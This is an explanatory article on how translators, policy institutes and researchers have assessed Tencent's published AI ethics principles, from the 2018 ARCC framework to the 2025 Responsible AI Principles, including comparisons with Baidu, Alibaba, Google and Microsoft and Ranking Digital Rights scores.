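# How Outside Analysts Have Assessed Tencent's AI Ethics

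## What Tencent has said about AI ethics, and who has examined it

Tencent is a Chinese internet company based in Shenzhen. It runs the messaging and payment app WeChat (Weixin in Chinese), publishes video games, sells cloud computing and develops the Hunyuan family of AI models. More than a billion people use its social platforms, and more than 700 of its product use cases rely on AI, according to Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026). Like many large technology companies, Tencent has published ethical principles for AI. These are short, voluntary statements of what AI systems should be like and how the company means to manage their risks. People outside the company have translated these statements, compared them with other companies' principles and looked for evidence of what Tencent does in practice.

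The Tencent Research Institute, the company's in-house policy and social research body, reportedly issued six principles for AI in 2017. In September 2018 Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, raised the four ideas that became ARCC (available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable; pronounced "ark"), and an English essay on them followed in May 2019. Narrower documents came later, including a report on explainable AI in 2022 and a policy on AI data security in 2023. The Swiss business school IMD mentions both in its profile of the company. In January 2024 Tencent released a research report on the security and ethics of large models, the technology behind chatbots. The current text, the Tencent Responsible AI Principles, dates from 2025.

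### Pony Ma's questions and Jason Si's "ark"

Pony Ma (Ma Huateng), Tencent's co-founder and chairman, gave a keynote speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2018. Fujian University of Technology's compilation of speeches from the event, *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, includes a Chinese transcript. Most of the speech was about business, including research ties between China and the United States, connecting WeChat's users with devices and services, and Tencent's software for reading medical scans. Ma then turned to the social effects of AI. He said it might become a master key to the potential of every earlier technology, and that criminals in China were already using it to hide the spread of computer viruses and to target online fraud more precisely. *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum* (Xu, 2018), a news report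 published the same day, opened with that warning.

Ma closed with four questions for people who work on AI. Can AI be knowable, with transparent, explainable algorithms? Can it be controllable, how can people stop it from harming individuals or humanity as a whole, and must a particular person still answer for its decisions? Can as many people as possible use it, so that the gains spread and no technology gap opens? And can it be reliable, repairing its own flaws fast enough to be safe and stable? He did not answer the questions or commit Tencent to anything on them. The English wording was loose from the start. *Business leaders have their say on AI* (Zhang, 2018) rendered the questions as whether AI will be known, controlled, available and reliable.

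Jason Si (Si Xiao), a doctor of law who is a Tencent vice president and dean of the Tencent Research Institute, turned the questions into principles. He oversees the company's industry analysis and policy research on the digital economy, platform governance and new technology, according to the biography in CUHK Faculty of Law's *Jason 个人信息* (2026). He also holds posts at several universities in Hong Kong and mainland China and sits on the council of the China Law Society. The institute works close to government. It edited *Artificial Intelligence: A National Strategic Initiative* (2021) with Tencent AI Lab and a law research centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which advises government departments on legislation. In May 2026 the institute and the University of Hong Kong held a forum on living with AI, where Si gave a keynote speech, as HKU Faculty of Law's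 *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026) records. ARCC thus came from the policy side of Tencent, while separate laboratories did the technical work on AI.

In its English outline of ARCC, the Tencent Research Institute credits Ma with the four principles and Si with translating and elaborating them. Si said that an "ethical ark" should protect the healthy development of AI, as Noah's Ark preserved human civilisation. In December 2018 he presented Tencent's AI philosophy at a law and policy conference of Peking and Stanford universities. The timeline in TechNode's *Beijing AI principles* (2019) includes the event.

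Alongside the ARCC acronym, Tencent developed a slogan, 科技向善, which it translates as "Tech for Good". This is also the name of a project that Si started at the company. Tencent's social responsibility report for 2017 (Tencent, 2019) already used the phrase in the title of a message from Chen Yidan, another co-founder. *马化腾再谈“科技向善”* (Chen Chao, 2019) reports that on 6 May 2019 Ma said he hoped the phrase would become Tencent's vision and mission. He explained it as using technology well, avoiding its abuse and making technology solve the problems that its own development causes. *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people* (Lau, 2019) describes how a senior Tencent executive promoted "AI for Good" as the slogan's application to AI at a summit in Dubai that same spring. Tencent now gives "Value for Users, Tech for Good" as its mission and vision, and names Tech for Good as the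 foundation of its current AI principles, which do not mention ARCC.

### What ARCC asks for

Tencent explained ARCC in English in the Tencent Research Institute's outline, in the institute's slides, *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), and in an essay of May 2019. The World Economic Forum published the essay as *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI*, and TechNode (2019) reprinted it under Si's name. The three versions mostly agree, though the essay uses both "comprehensive" and "comprehensible" for one of the Cs.

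"Available" mainly means that AI should reach as many people as possible, and Si mentions people in developing areas, the elderly and the disabled in particular. The institute adds that AI should respect human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, and should enhance human intelligence rather than compete with it. Si also argues that an available AI must be fair, which in practice means a reasonable algorithm and data that are accurate, current, complete, relevant, unbiased and representative. Developers should look for bias and remove it while they build the system, an approach the institute calls "ethics by design". Further checks suggested in the outline include impact assessments, algorithmic audits and ethics boards. Si's example of availability is Miying, Tencent's system for screening medical images, which worked with radiologists in hundreds of hospitals and passed high-risk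 cases to specialists. The example illustrates access to medicine but doesn't address whether the system works equally well for different groups of patients, which the fairness clause would require someone to check.

The institute uses "reliable" to cover safety in the ordinary engineering sense. Developers should protect systems against cyberattacks and unintended consequences, and test them until they meet reasonable expectations of performance. Si pointed to Tencent's self-driving cars, which had covered more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before the company received a licence to test them on public roads in Shenzhen. The heading also covers privacy, and asks developers to comply with privacy requirements, guard against data abuse and design for privacy from the outset. The outline and the essay add "digital, physical and political" security. Neither defines "political" security,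 and the 2020 slides replace the word with "social".

The "comprehensible" principle addresses the black-box problem. Even the developers of a neural network often cannot tell why it produced a given output, and Si warned that finding the cause of a car accident involving an algorithm might take years. The institute proposes "differential transparency", under which different audiences receive different information, rather than asking companies to publish their algorithms. Regulators need technical depth, users need an explanation they can follow, and protecting intellectual property is a legitimate reason to withhold some information. In the slides, the institute adds data privacy and the safety of AI applications as reasons to limit disclosure. The principle also contains ARCC's strongest language about individuals. Users should know a system's purpose, function, limitations and impact,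 and be able to challenge decisions that AI makes or assists. Victims of AI-caused harm should get relief.

The last principle, "controllable", is that human beings should "always" be in charge, as Si wrote. Benefits must substantially outweigh controllable risks, and someone must define the boundary of AI's application. The institute also applies the precautionary principle to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence (systems that would match or exceed people across most kinds of thinking), and says they should serve humanity's interests if they ever appear. But Si wrote that fear of extinction should not stop people from pursuing a better future with new technology. The 2020 slides add that humans take responsibility for AI, which Ma had asked about in Shanghai but the outline leaves out.

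None of the three versions includes a deadline, a measurable threshold or a Tencent office responsible for checking compliance. In the institute's outline, ethics is "just the beginning", and Si placed ARCC at the light end of a spectrum of rules that runs from social conventions and self-regulation through standards and regulations to criminal and international law.

It is also unclear whether ARCC was ever company policy. The asset manager Federated Hermes met Tencent in January 2019 and encouraged it to disclose how it considered AI ethics. Federated Hermes published its own expectations on responsible AI that May, then recommended that Tencent adopt principles for the ethical use of AI. Ma had posed his four questions months earlier, so Federated Hermes either did not know of ARCC or did not regard it as a commitment by the company. The second explanation fits the texts better, because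 ARCC describes what AI in general should be.

### The Responsible AI Principles

Tencent's page of current principles is undated. The best evidence for their date is the company's report on 2025, published in April 2026. In it, Tencent listed the same five points and wrote that it had "formalised" its commitment to Responsible AI principles in 2025. Some version existed earlier, since Tencent mentioned in its report on 2023 that it had defined principles "internally" to guide the use of AI. Tencent lists the current principles in the data privacy and security section of its website.

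Tencent opens the page with a paragraph on the uses of AI in its business, where it claims "robust internal governance". Five numbered points follow, without thematic headings. Tencent says AI should always serve humanity, in line with Tech for Good. It says it continuously refines its framework for managing AI risks, which covers privacy, data security, algorithmic fairness and the prevention of misuse. It also says it has a mechanism for identifying and responding to risks during research, deployment and operation, with "safety red lines". Finally, it says it tells users what its AI can and cannot do, and works with others in the industry on technical standards and responsible deployment.

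| Subject | ARCC | Responsible AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | As many people as possible, with attention to those whom technology has left behind | Humanity |
| Fairness | Standards for data, removal of bias, possible audits and ethics boards | One item in a list of risk areas |
| Privacy and security | Privacy by design, testing, defence against attacks | Risk management from research to operation |
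| Information for users | Purpose, function, limitations and impact | Capabilities and limitations, with explanations or "identifiers" |
| Redress | A right to challenge decisions, relief for victims | No mention |
| Human control | People in charge, boundaries on use, precaution about future AI | No mention; "red lines" without a list |
| Misuse | Safeguards against data abuse | Prevention of technological misuse in general |
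| Work with industry | No separate item | Standards, community development and partnerships |

Redress and human control are the largest losses in the move from ARCC to the five points. Someone harmed by a Tencent system could have cited ARCC in a complaint, at least rhetorically, but the five points contain nothing comparable. The red lines may cover part of what ARCC meant by "controllable", but nobody outside the company can tell without a list of them.

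Under the older ARCC text, AI "should be" one thing or another, but nobody in particular is responsible for making it so. In four of the five current points, Tencent writes about itself, using phrases such as "we have established" and "we communicate", and an outsider can at least try to check such claims.

Tencent's 2025 report has more detail than the page of principles, including some of what the principles lack. An AI Technical Committee, made up of technical leads from the business groups, coordinates work across departments and provides security assessments of AI projects. Technical, security, operational and legal staff review models jointly before launch. After launch, Tencent monitors accuracy, stability and fairness with automated tools and manual samples, and users can report problems. The company also describes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses,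 and bias mitigation from the earliest design stages, which is close to Si's ethics by design. The group's cloud business, Tencent Cloud, holds a certificate under ISO 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. These measures are considerably more concrete than ARCC, but in its chapter on responsible AI Tencent gives no results from the red-teaming, no number of projects that the committee changed or stopped, and no account of what happens when a model crosses a red line.

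### The outside analysts

Outside analysts have examined these texts in different ways. Translators and China specialists start from the Chinese wording. They include Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter ChinAI, and DigiChina, a US-based project that began at the think tank New America and later moved to Stanford. New America's *Translation* of a draft pledge by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance identifies Tencent as one of the alliance's 29 vice-chairs. Academic researchers have compared the principles of several companies, while policy institutes have studied Chinese AI ethics as a whole. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, published by MERICS, a German institute for research on China, takes this broader approach. Few of these analysts write about Tencent alone.

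Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, reports in English on AI safety in China. It is not part of Tencent, so outside views of the company are not always Western.

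## Translations and readings by China specialists

Foreign readers of ARCC mostly rely on Tencent's own English text. An independent translator can return to the Chinese, show where a Chinese word has two possible English meanings, and notice when a company's phrase also appears in government documents. In *ChinAI Newsletter*, Ding assumes that the people who know most about Chinese AI are Chinese people writing in Chinese, and he translates their articles and reports roughly once a week. Such work is good evidence of what Tencent's researchers wrote and had read, but it can't establish whether the company acted on any of it.

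Translators also decide what English readers get to see. Ding often previews ten Chinese articles and lets subscribers vote on the next one to feature, so the choice partly reflects what interests foreign readers. DigiChina focuses on policy documents and appears never to have translated any of Tencent's own texts on AI ethics. The closest text it has translated is an industry pledge that Tencent may have signed.

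### The Chinese behind ARCC

Pony Ma's four questions in Shanghai centered on the words 可知, 可控, 可用 and 可靠. All four begin with 可 ("can be"), and a literal translation might be "knowable, controllable, usable and reliable". Jason Si's English acronym put access first and moved control from second place to last.

"Available" is narrower than 可用, since people can have access to a product that is no use to them. But Ma had asked whether as many people as possible could use AI, so Si's word fits the speech. "Comprehensible" sets a higher standard than 可知. An engineer with the right records may be able to find out why a system refused someone a loan, even if the applicant can't follow the explanation. The stray "comprehensive" in the May 2019 essay is a slip, since 知 means "to know".

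"Controllable" is harder to interpret, because the Chinese government uses the same word. MERICS quotes the State Council's 2017 AI development plan, which aims at the "safe, reliable and controllable development of AI". The plan used two of Ma's four words more than a year before his speech. By June 2019, "safety and controllability" was also one of the Ministry of Science and Technology's eight governance principles. Ma may not have taken his vocabulary from the plan, since engineers anywhere want reliable, controllable systems, but Chinese officials would have found the words familiar. Si wrote that human beings should be in charge, but he did not specify whether he meant users, the company or regulators.

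Knowledge of official language can also mislead readers. The early English versions of ARCC call for "digital, physical and political" security, a phrase that more likely comes from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* than from party doctrine. That widely read report of February 2018, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, sorts threats from AI into the same three categories in the same order, and its political threats include surveillance and mass manipulation. But MERICS describes political security as a superior goal of the Communist Party, which the party uses to justify its control of the legal system, so someone who read MERICS alongside ARCC might conclude that Tencent wants AI to protect the party. Tencent later changed "political" to "social", but this doesn't settle the question, because MERICS reads "societal security" in the ministry's principles as another name for stability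 on the party's terms.

### The industry's joint pledge

On 31 May 2019 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) released a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline and invited comments until the end of June. Institutions led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry, had set up the alliance in October 2017. The DigiChina translators, whose English version New America published that June, called the alliance "pseudo-official". It had more than 250 regular members and more than 125 council members, and Tencent ranked above both groups as a vice-chair.

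The draft has eighteen articles. Signatories would uphold human freedom and dignity, avoid harm and treat people fairly. They would also take on more specific duties:

- People must be able to supervise an AI system and take it over promptly.
- Signatories collect personal information only where this is lawful, legitimate and necessary, with stronger protection for minors.
- They define responsibilities at every stage, from research to operation, so that the responsible party can be found quickly after harm occurs.
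- They keep testing algorithms for discrimination by race, gender, nationality, age or religion.
- They carry out ethical reviews and help to retrain workers whose jobs AI has replaced.

Parts of the alliance's draft would have required more of Tencent than ARCC did. The alliance wanted signatories to be able to accurately describe, monitor and reproduce a system's decision-making, whereas the Tencent Research Institute accepted intellectual property as a reason to withhold information. Signatories would also have promised to "strive to break data islands and platform monopolies", which would have been awkward for Tencent as the owner of WeChat. Unlike ARCC, however, the draft gives individuals no right to challenge a decision.

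In their introduction, the translators cited two phrases, "self-discipline" and 安全可控, as signs that the pledge fitted wider trends in Chinese digital governance. They translated the second as "secure/safe and controllable" because 安全 covers both safety and security. MERICS explains self-discipline as the Chinese leadership's wish for companies to regulate themselves while regulators keep the final say over the rules. In a 2020 white paper, CAICT identified companies as the main governors of AI in the near term. On this reading, a Chinese company that writes ethical principles is doing what the government asked of it, so the principles are weaker evidence of independent conviction, though that doesn't make them insincere.

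The translators also cautioned that it was unclear whether all the alliance's members would sign a final version. Tencent's seat is therefore evidence that it held a senior position in the body that issued the draft, but not that it wrote or agreed to any of the articles.

Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, took a more hopeful view of the draft in a 2020 essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation. She described Article 10, which covers ethical reviews, industry self-governance and supervision, as unique among AI principles in China and abroad. She thought it introduced much stronger enforcement into a field that still consisted mostly of soft law, if the pledge ever materialised. That seems generous, since the draft doesn't specify who would review whom or what would happen to a company that broke the pledge, and the alliance reserves the right to revise and interpret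 the text. The DigiChina translators were more accurate in calling the contents "relatively general". MERICS later described the pledge as action-oriented, but it cited Gal's essay for this, so the two judgements aren't independent.

Gal says less about Tencent itself. In March 2019, during the annual meetings of China's legislature and its political advisory body, the heads of Baidu and Tencent submitted proposals calling for ethical principles and rules for AI. According to Gal, Baidu's proposal was about sharing distinctively Chinese wisdom with AI ethicists abroad, while Tencent's dealt with the uses of AI in society and their consequences. Tencent's focus is consistent with what Ma had said in Shanghai, where he asked about access and harm and did not appeal to Chinese tradition.

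She presents both proposals as companies' efforts to align with a developing discussion, which casts Tencent as a follower. MERICS gives industry a larger role, noting that much of the companies' research came before the government increased its attention to the subject. It cites the 2017 Chinese original of *Artificial Intelligence: A National Strategic Initiative*, which contains one of China's earliest in-depth discussions of AI safety. The dates support MERICS's view, since the book and Ma's speech both came before the pledge and the ministry's principles. But Tencent wrote the book with CAICT, the same academy that led the alliance, so the company's thinking is difficult to separate from the government's.

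### Jeffrey Ding on the 2024 report

At a forum on 24 January 2024, five years after ARCC, the Tencent Research Institute released a 76-page report on the security and ethics of large models. This time an outside translator, Ding, worked through the text, introducing it in ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024), published on 5 February, and continuing a week later.

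In a change from ARCC, people who build and attack AI models joined the lawyers and policy researchers in writing the new report. The institute wrote it with Tencent's Zhuque Lab and Hunyuan model team, as well as a Tsinghua University graduate school in Shenzhen and a Zhejiang University laboratory for blockchain and data security. Zhuque Lab looks for weaknesses in AI systems, publishes an open-source platform for testing them, and reports that it has helped Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA fix vulnerabilities.

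The report's five chapters cover trends in the development of large language models, the opportunities and challenges of security, security frameworks, best practices, and value alignment, which is work to make a model's behaviour fit human intentions and values. The chapter on best practices includes examples of how Tencent protects Hunyuan, so it has more to do with the company's own products than anything in ARCC does.

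The translation of 安全 greatly affects what the report seems to be about. In his issue of 5 February, Ding wrote "Security" in the headline and "Safety" in the heading above the translation. By 2026 he was writing "safety/security". In English, security means defending a model against attackers, while AI safety usually means preventing harm by the model itself, including harm that nobody intended. With "safety" in its title, the report looks like Tencent's contribution to the international debate on AI safety, whereas with "security" it looks like a report mostly about protecting software, with a chapter on values at the end. Zhuque Lab's role supports the security reading for the middle chapters. Ding also opened the first issue with the joke that "blue-teaming is red-teaming". It probably refers to the Chinese habit of calling the attacking side in an exercise blue, where English speakers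 call it red, so that a word-for-word translation would turn Tencent's attackers into defenders.

The Tencent team drew on Western work. The links accompanying Ding (2024), *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment in Large Model Security & Ethics*, include the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of the ten most critical vulnerabilities in applications built on language models. The project is an international group of security specialists. Ding remembered the list two years later when he found that CAICT had cited it too. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, he called Chinese scholars and policymakers "very plugged into" global developments in AI governance. He was discussing CAICT's report, and the shared list only partly supports applying his remark to Tencent. Security engineers everywhere face similar attacks and use the same reference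 works, whether or not they agree on which values a model should have.

The phrase "value alignment" obscures that disagreement. The Chinese term, 价值对齐, is a direct translation of the English, so it is easily translated back. But since August 2023 Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a Chinese company can't leave these out when it aligns a chatbot. The chapter covers many of the same techniques as American alignment research, but English readers who assume it has the same aim may be mistaken.

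Ding's main comment on the substance is that the institute directly links value alignment and responsible AI to faster innovation in language models. Tencent itself emphasizes this link in the report's Chinese subtitle, which roughly means "leading large-model innovation with responsible AI". Si had argued in 2019 that fear shouldn't stop people from pursuing new technology. The 2024 report goes further and presents ethics as a help to innovation.

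Cao (2026), a senior researcher at the institute, continues its work on the subject in *2026大模型伦理深度观察*, which covers four topics: whether people can see how a model reaches its decisions, value alignment, frameworks for developing the most advanced models safely, and whether AI systems might one day deserve moral consideration. He describes a shift from controlling what AI does to understanding how it thinks and whether it is sincere, or in Ma's terms, from 可控 towards 可知. He also admits that developers are deploying ever more powerful systems while knowing little about their inner workings. This is franker than Tencent's five current principles, but a researcher's essay doesn't commit the Hunyuan team to anything.

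### MERICS on principles and incentives

MERICS called Tencent's principles the most detailed that any Chinese company had produced by 2021. But it found that few companies had turned their commitments into concrete procedures, and that it was unclear whether the declarations changed research and development or only improved reputations. One explanation it offered was that companies hesitate because safeguards require time and money. The other was that the government is often both a major customer and a source of support, which gives companies political and financial reasons to supply whatever the security services want, and little room to refuse.

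Most of the evidence for the second explanation concerns other companies. MERICS links Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk to software for tracking ethnic minorities. It also reports that Alibaba developed facial recognition that could detect Uighurs and that iFlytek supplied speech recognition for police monitoring of minority languages. Its account of surveillance doesn't name Tencent. The text and notes usually mention Tencent in connection with something it wrote or said: ARCC, its March 2019 proposal, its 2017 book and the "AI for Good" campaign.

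The one exception involved another company's product, the face-swapping app ZAO. In August 2019 the app angered users over its handling of their data and copyright infringements. WeChat then restricted some access to it, citing security risks. The episode shows that Tencent could act quickly on a risk from AI when it had a reason to. But according to MERICS, the restriction followed both the public outcry and the regulators' intervention, and it hurt another company more than Tencent. It is therefore poor evidence of what Tencent would do if one of its own profitable products conflicted with ARCC.

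The argument about political pressure still applies to Tencent, because it depends on China's political system more than on any one company's contracts, but it needs a different example. Tencent's most sensitive asset is WeChat, which holds a vast store of messages and payments, and the relevant pressures are censorship and official access to data. MERICS mentions both in general terms. It cites a 2018 CAICT white paper that recommended using AI to automate censorship and monitor public opinion, and it argues that Chinese data protection law restricts companies but leaves the state almost free to collect what it wants. It doesn't investigate how either pressure affects WeChat, and doing so would be a better test of Tencent's principles.

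Tencent could answer that good conduct is in its interest. MERICS partly agrees, since companies want to avoid a backlash from regulators or the public, and Chinese users do protest. In a 2019 survey, more than 70 percent of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. The institute's claim that responsible AI leads to innovation is a version of the same argument. The argument works as long as customers, regulators and shareholders all want the same thing, but it doesn't help when the state asks for something ARCC would forbid, which is the case that worries MERICS.

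A stronger reply is that MERICS's account of company procedures dates from 2021. Tencent now claims "robust internal governance", and its report on 2025 sets out procedures. If they work as described, Tencent is no longer one of the many companies with principles but no procedures. However, MERICS's account of Megvii is a reason to ask for more than a company's own description. Megvii was one of the few companies that had set up an AI ethics committee, but one of the international members it listed said he had never joined.

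## Comparisons with Baidu, Alibaba, Google and Microsoft

MERICS called Tencent's principles the most detailed in China after reading other companies' texts as well. Researchers usually compare dozens of such texts through content analysis. They decide which documents qualify, list themes, mark the passages that belong to each theme and count the documents that mention it. They often leave Tencent out at the first step. Two of the best-known studies include Google and Microsoft but no Chinese company.

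### Counting principles

In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) analyzed 27 sets of principles, largely by computer. They chose keywords by hand for ten topics, such as fairness, privacy and safety. A program trained on news articles then ranked other words by how similar their use was to that of each keyword, and the researchers cut the list at the first word whose meaning clearly differed from the keyword's. They counted a document as covering a topic if it contained any word on that topic's final list. Companies wrote a lot about collaboration and relatively little about security and privacy. The researchers suggested this might be because security and privacy are sensitive subjects for business.

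All three researchers worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, yet the only Chinese entry in their sample appears to be a set of "harmonious" principles on their own institute's website. Timing probably explains Tencent's absence. The paper dates from December 2018 and covers itemized principles. Pony Ma had asked questions that September, and Jason Si was still presenting the answers in December.

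ARCC would have been hard to classify with this method, because none of its four English headings is among the hand-picked keywords. The program might have matched "controllable" with "controllability", which counts towards safety, but it could easily have missed "available" and "comprehensible". The researchers usually extracted only the headings and any comments needed to explain them. A search of the Tencent Research Institute's full outline would have found fairness, privacy, audits and superintelligence. The mention of superintelligence would have made Tencent unusual, since most of the 27 proposals did not cover it.

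*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) coded 84 documents and identified eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The list includes four documents from Japan and one each from South Korea, Singapore and India, but none from China. Tencent may again be missing because of timing, since its English essay came out in May 2019, a month before the preprint. Timing can't explain the absence of every Chinese text, and language is the more likely reason for the rest.

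*An Overview of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the list to 146 documents and explicitly accepted only those in English or with an official English translation. Several of the researchers worked in Shenzhen, Tencent's home city, and two worked for Huawei, so Western scholars aren't the only ones who restrict their reviews this way. The same five principles ranked highest. The paper gives counts by year, country and type of issuer, but no results for individual companies.

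*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a well-known study of 36 documents by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, includes the six principles that the Tencent Research Institute issued in 2017, but not ARCC. It sorts the documents into eight themes and finds that all of them touch on fairness, while 69 percent mention human control of technology. Jobin and colleagues have no separate category for human control, so they would have counted ARCC's last principle under other categories.

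A count also gives very different promises equal weight. Jobin and colleagues found that some documents on transparency called for companies to disclose source code, while others called for them to describe a system's limitations. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, whereas companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Tencent's "differential transparency", which lets companies keep some information back, would count the same as a demand to publish the code. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) raises a similar problem with governments' principles. It compares those of a Chinese national committee with those of the European Union's expert group, and argues that principles which look alike can differ in meaning and serve different goals.

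Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, surveyed the field country by country instead of counting themes. They mentioned ARCC and looked for an internal ethics board at Tencent, but found no sign of one. This is embarrassing for Tencent because the institute's own outline was recommending ethics boards to AI developers at about that time, although the finding does not cover the committee that the company describes today.

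### Five companies side by side

Direct comparisons of Chinese and American companies remain rare, and newer work often compares governments. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), for instance, compares the frameworks of the European Union, the United States and China with that of the engineering association IEEE. The table below therefore only illustrates the method and does not report the findings of any study.

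The texts differ considerably in length. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, announced four principles in May 2018: AI must above all be safe and controllable, it should give people more equal access to technology, it should help them learn and grow instead of replacing them, and its ultimate aim is more freedom and possibility. Microsoft's six principles, also from 2018, are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Under Alibaba's six, from 2022, technology should put people first, be inclusive and upright, be safe and reliable, protect privacy, be trustworthy and controllable, and be open to shared governance. Google's 2018 principles, which Google's *AI Responsibility* reproduces in English and Chinese, consist of seven objectives with explanations and a list of uses that the company "will not pursue". In February 2025 Google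 replaced them with a shorter text about bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration.

| | Tencent (ARCC, 2018–2020) | Baidu (2018) | Alibaba (2022) | Microsoft (2018) | Google (2018) | Google (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Yes | As equal access | As inclusiveness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | Yes | No | No | As transparency | Yes | No |
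| Human control | Yes | As "controllable" | As "controllable" | No | Yes | As oversight |
| Accountability | In the 2020 slides | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not by name |
| Limits on use | Asks for a boundary, names no use | No | No | No | Four excluded areas | No |

The marks for Baidu, Alibaba and Microsoft are based on their headline principles, so the longer texts have an advantage. A blank may only mean the company dealt with the subject elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues similarly warned that low coverage in their own ranking can reflect a different emphasis rather than neglect.

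ARCC compares well with the other companies' principles. It is closest to Google's older text, and in places the two are nearly interchangeable. Under both, benefits should substantially outweigh risks, privacy should be designed in from the start, and people should have a way to contest what a system does. ARCC covers data quality more fully, while Google more readily acknowledged that fairness is contested, writing that telling fair bias from unfair "is not always simple" and differs between cultures.

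The main difference was in the limits on use. Google ruled out weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technology that contravenes international law and human rights, and technology likely to cause overall harm. It made an exception to the last exclusion where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The other three were specific enough for employees or journalists to hold the company to them, while ARCC has nothing as specific.

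Google had warned that its list of uses it would refuse "may evolve", and it dropped the list in its 2025 revision. It now promises human oversight in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but no longer names any use it refuses. A researcher comparing the companies in 2024 would have put Google clearly ahead of Tencent on limits, but a year later would have found that none of the five had such a list. The older version was still on Google's developer site for China in July 2026.

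Tencent has also rewritten its principles. If the comparison used the five current points instead of ARCC, Tencent would lose its mark for human control. Any comparison of principles therefore needs to give the date of each text.

The table can't show whether companies enforce the principles it lists. Microsoft, for example, has an internal standard that turns its six principles into requirements for product teams, but a company with the same six principles and no such standard would get the same marks.

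### What the companies disclose

Ranking Digital Rights, a research initiative that began in 2013, avoids part of this problem by grading what companies publish about their actual services. It checks more than 300 aspects of company policy on governance, freedom of expression and privacy (Ranking Digital Rights, 2025). The 2025 edition, the newest, covers 14 companies and 43 services (*Executive Summary*, 2025). For Tencent, the researchers assessed WeChat, QQ, the social network QZone and Tencent Cloud.

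None of the companies did well. Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*, a summary of the results, reports that Microsoft came first with 50 percent, followed by Google's parent company, Alphabet, with 49. Alibaba and Baidu each scored 33 percent, and Tencent came eleventh with 30.

Tencent's 2025 score was still an improvement. The company scored 22 percent in 2017, and in 2019 it disclosed less than any of its peers about how it governs users' rights, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Tencent Holdings Limited* (2019). In the 2022 edition it scored 25 percent and tied with Amazon for last place. The 2022 and 2025 editions used the same indicators, so the five-point gain between them does not come from a change in the scale. Comparisons with the years before 2020 are less reliable, because new questions about algorithms and targeted advertising lowered most companies' scores in 2020.

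Much of the recent gain came from governance, where Jie Zhang's *Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency* (2025) puts Tencent's improvement at nearly 15 points. Global Voices' *Global digital rights report reveals unexpected boost in transparency* (2025) reports that the company joined the United Nations Global Compact, pledged to uphold the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and outlined three tiers of oversight. Tencent also promised to "carefully review" government demands for user information and to notify users where the law allows.

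Zhang, a lead researcher on Tencent's 2022 scorecard, attributes the company's improvement more to investors than to conscience. That year the rating agency Sustainalytics downgraded Tencent over its part in China's internet censorship, and dozens of investors with environmental and social criteria sold more than $1 billion of its shares. Alibaba and Baidu improved over the same period, which is consistent with pressure on all three companies. But the argument relies on timing, not on evidence from inside Tencent. If Zhang is right, investors such as Federated Hermes were sensible to press Tencent on AI ethics.

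The scores on algorithms are the most relevant to ARCC because they concern what users should know under ARCC. Ranking Digital Rights gives a separate score for the openness of algorithms. Tencent got 8 percent, against an average of 21 percent, and tied for last with Apple, Amazon and Samsung.

Chinese law can't be the main reason for Tencent's poor result, because Alibaba scored 36 percent under the same law, second only to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) notes that Alibaba became the first Chinese company to explain in detail how its primary algorithmic systems work. China had introduced rules on recommendation algorithms by 2022, but Ranking Digital Rights observed at the time that Tencent's information about its systems remained incomplete. Ranking Digital Rights' assessment is about as close as outside researchers have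 come to testing one of ARCC's promises.

The law explains more of the gap on government demands. Alphabet scored 82 percent on that subject in 2025. In 2022 Tencent had published nothing about how it handled official requests for censorship or user data, which Ranking Digital Rights called unsurprising given China's political and legal environment. Part of the gap between Tencent and the American companies in the overall ranking is therefore due to differences between the countries they operate from.

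A good score doesn't guarantee good conduct. Ranking Digital Rights credited Meta with explaining its algorithms better but called their purposes a "fundamental concern". The cut-off for the 2025 edition was August 2024, before Tencent formalised its Responsible AI Principles, and the graded services didn't include a Hunyuan chatbot. Tencent may have become more open since then, which a future edition could show.

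### Comparing models instead of principles

Researchers can also question the companies' models instead of studying their texts. Liu Haijiang and colleagues did this with Chinese and Western language models in a study published in *Technology for Good* (2025), the proceedings of a conference at the National University of Singapore. Tencent funded the conference, supplied one of the keynote speakers and published the proceedings jointly with the university's Centre for Governance and Sustainability.

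The study brings together several existing tests, many of them from the team's earlier papers. In one, the researchers give models dilemmas between two values, such as truth and loyalty, and check whether the models' choices stay the same as the stakes rise. In another, they have models answer World Values Survey questions as many different Americans or Chinese people, and measure how much the distribution of answers differs from that of real respondents.

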